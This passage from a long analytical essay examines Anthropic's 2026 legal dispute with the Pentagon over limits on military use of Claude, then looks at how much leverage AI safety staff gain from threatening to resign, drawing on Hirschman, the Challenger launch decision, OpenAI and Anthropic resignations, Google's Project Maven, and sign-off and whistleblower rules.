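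The ban on dealing with military contractors was far more dangerous. Anthropic predicted that if all the measures stood, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". The government offered no evidence against this forecast, but Anthropic made it to persuade a judge. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation has already cost it billions in lost business. That seems high, because Lin has blocked the broadest measures since the spring.

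The losses described in her judgment are smaller. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched from Claude to a competitor for its work with the FDA. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A cautious contractor may drop Claude even from work that the designation doesn't cover.

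It is harder to show that Anthropic gained anything by refusing. Its valuation rose during the dispute, and it sold shares to the public in November, but investors may have bought them for unrelated reasons. There is stronger evidence that refusing improved its reputation. Retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google all filed briefs supporting it in the D.C. Circuit. The docket lists only one outside brief supporting the department. The support from rivals' employees suggests that some engineers came to think better of Anthropic as a place to work, though signing a brief is much easier than changing jobs.

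### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

The Pentagon found another willing supplier within hours, but moving its work took about seven months. In March its chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI (*The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, Tech Times, 2026). *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-September, shortly after the 180 days ran out, the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work and expected to finish by the end of the month.

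The department therefore had to pay for a migration and test unfamiliar systems during what the D.C. Circuit called an active military conflict. It also risked losing access to Anthropic's newest models, though the government did not give up that access entirely. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's new model, Mythos. In September, a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

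The department's seven months of dependence on Claude might have given Anthropic some leverage, but the company didn't try to use it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Withdrawing Claude suddenly would have hurt the military, but it would also have confirmed the department's argument that Anthropic couldn't be trusted. Trump had threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help with the transition.

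### Why Anthropic could hold out

Hegseth's threat was credible, and he carried it out, but Anthropic still refused, partly because most of its income came from elsewhere and partly because it could expect the courts to reduce the damage. If the company thought the full ban would cost it $4 billion and a judge had a 75% chance of quickly blocking it, its expected loss was $1 billion, which may have seemed tolerable for a company of its size.

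Lin ruled 27 days after the ban, and her order took effect a week later. As with Lisa Cook at the Federal Reserve, the temporary order may have mattered more than the final judgment. Without it, Anthropic would have had to wait six months for relief while contractors cut ties with it.

Anthropic's leaders also had less to fear from inside the company than OpenAI's board did in 2023. The founders control most of the votes on general matters, and staff who joined a company that advertised its concern for safety had less reason to revolt over a refusal made on safety grounds. There is little direct evidence of what staff thought, but the Pentagon had no obvious way to turn them against Amodei.

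Giving in would also have damaged Amodei's credibility with readers, customers and his own staff, because in January he had published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. But outsiders couldn't have been sure he would hold firm, since in February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally.

### Why the department didn't concede

The department had less to lose by holding out as it moved its work. By October it had little to gain from a settlement, and it could not recover most of what it had spent on the migration.

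The Pentagon also had more at stake than one contract. If Anthropic had won an exception to the "any lawful use" rule, OpenAI, Google and xAI could have asked for exceptions too. Hegseth had also made it harder for himself to back down by announcing that the department's position "will never waver" and that his decision was final.

Michael's email suggests that a deal was still possible in private. Lin thought it plausible that the government would have quietly reached one after punishing Anthropic in public. But by then each side had said publicly that it would not change its position, so any compromise would have looked like one of them had surrendered.

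By the autumn, both sides could continue the dispute without serious harm. The department had other suppliers and Anthropic had other customers, so neither needed to concede.

### Keeping a position without winning the dispute

A company can keep its position without changing what the other side does. The results look very different depending on whether success means keeping that position or changing the other side's behavior.

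| Aim | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: keep both limits in its own terms | Achieved |
| Anthropic: supply the military on those terms | Failed |
| Anthropic: end the wider ban on agencies and contractors | Achieved in court, subject to appeal |
| Anthropic: remove both designations | One struck down, one upheld |
| Pentagon: use Claude for any lawful purpose | Failed |
| Pentagon: use AI without suppliers' limits | Apparently achieved with other suppliers |

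Anthropic succeeded if it mainly wanted to avoid taking part in uses it considered unsafe. Its refusal probably did much less to prevent those uses, because the department can use a rival's model instead. If that model is less reliable than Claude, the refusal may even have made matters worse.

Anthropic may have had some indirect influence. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" in their deal, which they might not have done without the public argument over Claude. Amodei told his staff it was "safety theater". Government policy, meanwhile, became stricter towards suppliers. Constantin reports that in June a presidential memo barred them from disabling, degrading or modifying, without the government's approval, a model that the armed forces depend on.

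Lin could stop the government from punishing Anthropic, but her orders left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Even if the full D.C. Circuit strikes down the second designation, the Pentagon won't have to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's limits on its use.

### What other suppliers may learn

Other suppliers now know that the department can exclude them under the 2018 law for openly enforcing limits on how it uses their products. Henderson warned that any replacement for Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026),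 CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, also warns of more uncertainty for contractors.

It is less clear whether a supplier should object in public. If Lin is right about the government's motives, Anthropic might have escaped the harshest measures by refusing quietly, but it would then have had no claim that the government was punishing its speech. If the D.C. Circuit is right, a quiet refusal would have led to the same exclusion.

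Anthropic's example is of limited use to a supplier that depends on military work. A company earning 80% of its revenue from the department might have run out of money before the August judgment, even with a strong case. Such a supplier would do better to agree on its limits with the department before signing a contract, although the department may reopen them later, as it did with Anthropic.

A joint refusal would have had a better chance of changing the department's policy. Hegseth could dismiss Anthropic's concerns partly because its rivals hadn't raised them. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the same two limits, the department would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to compel the companies under the Defense Production Act. But each rival stood to gain a contract by agreeing first.

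## Safety teams whose main threat is to resign

Anthropic's leaders could refuse the Pentagon because they controlled the product. A safety team inside an AI company usually tests models, writes reports and makes recommendations, but somebody else decides. If the decision goes against the team, its members can keep arguing, go public or leave, so they have less bargaining power than a board or a regulator.

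### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave (exit), or stay and try to change it (voice). The threat of exit can strengthen voice, because managers listen more carefully to a complaint from someone who might leave. But exit can also weaken voice, since the people who care most about quality often leave first. When the most demanding parents move their children out of a bad public school, the school hears fewer complaints and has less reason to improve.

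A safety tester can resign only once, unlike a strike, which workers can repeat because they return to their jobs. Suppose eight of a company's twenty safety testers would object to a rushed release. If all eight resign over the first one, nobody is left to object to the second.

Staying also has dangers, because colleagues may listen politely to a dissenter who will clearly never leave but do nothing in response. Hirschman discussed officials who opposed the Vietnam War but remained in President Johnson's administration. Their colleagues came to treat them as official doubters, whose objections were predictable and easy to discount. Johnson reportedly greeted one as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

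### What a threat to resign is worth

Suppose a company would gain $50 million by overriding its safety team and releasing a product early. Each tester who leaves costs it $500,000 for every month the job stays empty.

| Testers who leave | Cost if each job takes 4 months to fill | Cost if each job takes 12 months to fill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 million | $6 million |
| 10 | $20 million | $60 million |
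| 20 | $40 million | $120 million |

If the company can replace people in four months, it will go ahead even if the whole team leaves. If replacing them takes a year, ten resignations are enough to stop the release, provided the company is sure they will happen. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that the testers will follow through, at least 17 of them have to threaten to resign.

Testers may be willing to leave only if their colleagues do too, and a joint resignation is hard to organise without managers finding out. Microsoft solved this problem for OpenAI's staff in 2023 by offering all of them jobs, but safety staff who object to a release seldom have such an offer.

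The calculation also assumes that the company will miss the testers' work. If the testers delay every release by two weeks, an impatient manager may welcome their departure. Their threat to resign is therefore much weaker than the same threat from the engineers who build the product.

### The night before the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a freezing night before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the shuttle's booster rockets, feared that the rubber O-rings in the joints between rocket sections would seal too slowly in the cold. In a teleconference that evening, the company advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the joints on the coldest previous flight.

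NASA's booster managers objected to Thiokol's advice not to launch. Larry Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, and George Hardy said he was appalled by the advice but wouldn't launch against it. Thiokol could therefore block the launch by repeating its advice, but its engineers couldn't do so themselves because their managers decided what the company advised.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnie Thompson, argued their case again. Then the most senior manager present told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund had recommended against flying, but he changed his position under pressure from NASA and Thiokol's management, according to the Online Ethics Center. Four managers agreed to recommend a launch and did not ask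 the engineers to vote. Boisjoly, in *Ethical Decisions*, blames this private discussion for the decision to launch without restrictions.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation, so a vice-president in Utah signed it instead. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

Contractors normally had to show that the shuttle was ready to fly, but Boisjoly testified that the engineers that evening had to prove beyond doubt that it wasn't. They couldn't, partly because O-rings had also been damaged on a warm day. They had mostly compared flights on which damage occurred. Investigators later looked at all the flights for which they had data and found damage on all four with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature made no difference,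 the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. This strong evidence was available to the engineers that evening, but they had only a few hours to assemble it.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident called the launch decision flawed. The officials who made it didn't know that Thiokol had first advised against launching, or that its engineers still objected. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer. McDonald, who discovered that NASA's booster managers hadn't passed the engineers' concerns to their superiors, told the commission about the teleconference.

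The commission found that the trouble began long before the launch decision, when NASA and Thiokol failed to fix a badly designed joint and came to treat it as an acceptable risk. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses a book on the decision by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who argued that the managers had gradually come to see damaged O-rings as normal and weren't knowingly breaking rules. On her account, honest managers can override a safety team without thinking they are taking an unusual risk.

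A threat to resign would probably have done little that night, because the launch was about twelve hours away and losing the engineers would have hurt only later flights.

### OpenAI's safety teams in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI closed the team within days and reassigned its remaining members. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic. In October OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, whose leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving.

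Rosie Campbell, a member of that team, left soon afterwards. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified in Musk's case against OpenAI in May 2026 that the team studied the risks of artificial general intelligence and worried especially about a few companies gaining too much power. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) reports her testimony that OpenAI had shifted its focus from research to products. She also said that Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model. A partner can therefore release a product before even a team with a formal role in approving releases has evaluated it.

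Later in May 2024, after the departures, OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee, with Sam Altman as a member. He left it that September, when it became independent. The resignations may have contributed to these changes, but OpenAI was also starting to train a new model and had other reasons to reassure the public.

The departures had a clearer effect on OpenAI's exit agreements. The news site Vox revealed in May 2024 that people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they wouldn't promise never to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worried about safety, had refused to sign. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the condition and released most former employees from their promises, so people who left later risked less by speaking out.

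### Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, rather than on a safety team. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so losing him can't have hurt the company much.

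Coxon's public statement had far more effect than his absence. According to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), it drew 169 million views within five days, compared with 6 million for Leike's in 2024. He also left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested (Mills, *Scoop*, 2026), a costly signal that he meant what he said, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to do so.

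Coxon was easier to believe because people who still worked at Anthropic agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for ensuring that AI more capable than humans would obey its creators. Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". The company pointed to its safeguards in its official statement, but Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

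On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be necessary, but Amodei wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training.

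Coxon's resignation may have hurried the essay along, but it probably didn't cause it. Amodei is unlikely to have settled on a new policy in four days, and he said AI's drastically faster progress since the summer had helped convince him. In November he proposed principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The principles include giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have and limiting the speed of AI development to prevent full self-improvement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic's staff still have no power to stop a release if their managers decide the pace is safe.

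David Robinson was closer to OpenAI's release decisions. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches before resigning. In an Atlantic essay on 3 October, he called for the rigour of a nuclear plant. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", which he said were growing as systems became more capable.

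OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures, but it made no new commitment. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) notes that OpenAI had recently held back a model over safety concerns, but that was before Robinson's essay appeared. Robinson may also have been easy to replace, since a company can have someone else write its reports.

### Whether safety staff should leave

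In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies. He argued that their safety efforts aren't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also thinks they could do more good elsewhere. He founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. This doesn't make his argument wrong, but it gives him an interest in recruiting the people he is advising.

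Bengio accepts that staff who stay have much better information and resources than outsiders. A company may also replace those who leave with people who object less. If a tester would catch 60% of serious faults and a replacement 50%, the tester's departure lets through one more serious fault in every ten. The tester has to weigh that against whatever leaving achieves.

Hirschman noticed why the hope of limiting damage from inside can keep people in place too long. A researcher who leaves an AI company still has to live with what it releases, whereas someone who stops buying a bad car is rid of it. Staying to limit the damage therefore seems more important as the company becomes more dangerous. Coxon described colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen and tried only to make their own work as safe as possible.

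The case for leaving is strongest for people whose work mainly reassures customers and regulators, or who have a specific warning they can't give while employed. People who can stop a release, or can confirm what others reveal, have more reason to stay. Without Hubinger and his colleagues, Coxon would have been much easier to dismiss as a recent hire who misunderstood the company.

### Google's staff and Project Maven

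Collective refusal can work even when staff have no veto. In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Several thousand employees signed a letter in 2018 asking the company to stop, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it wouldn't renew the contract when it expired the following year. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

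The protesters had advantages that a safety team seldom has. Many were engineers whom Google needed for its other products, and competitors would have readily hired them. The initial contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million, though managers hoped for much more military work later. Google therefore had less to lose by conceding than by letting even a modest number of them resign.

Other companies took over the work, so the protest changed Google's conduct more than the Pentagon's capabilities. Google's managers, like Chicago's employers in 1886, had kept the power to withdraw what they conceded, and they later did. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles, and by June 2026 the Pentagon was testing Google's models as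 replacements for Claude.

### Turning advice into a veto

A sign-off rule forbids a release until a named person or team approves it. The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, and the safety team no longer has to threaten the company with a loss. In the EU, for example, a drug maker can't sell a batch of medicine until an expert called a qualified person has certified it.

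Allan McDonald's refusal to approve the Challenger launch shows how a rule requiring a signature can fail, because his superior at Thiokol signed instead. An AI company's rule would have to bar superiors from signing in place of the person responsible, and allow only the board to remove that person. It should also cover releases by partners, or a company like Microsoft could launch the product first.

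The safety team needs its own budget as well as a direct route to the board, because managers who can't overrule the team may still be able to cut its funding. After the Challenger accident, NASA created a safety office that reported directly to the agency's head. But investigators of the 2003 Columbia disaster found that safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding.

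Legal protection makes it safer to report a danger without resigning. After McDonald testified about Challenger, Thiokol demoted him and restored his position only under pressure from Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against certain safety staff who report concerns to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. The staff must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and regularly inform their directors about the reports made through it.

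The Californian Act covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might not cover a pretraining researcher like Coxon. It doesn't specifically protect statements to the press, and it doesn't give employees or the attorney general a broad power to block a release.

Since August 2026, EU whistleblower protection has covered reports of AI Act breaches, and the European Commission has been able to require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model and to fine it for refusing. The protection can also cover public statements if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. A tester in Europe who finds a serious breach can therefore report it to a body that can stop the product, but most people who test the leading models work in the United States.
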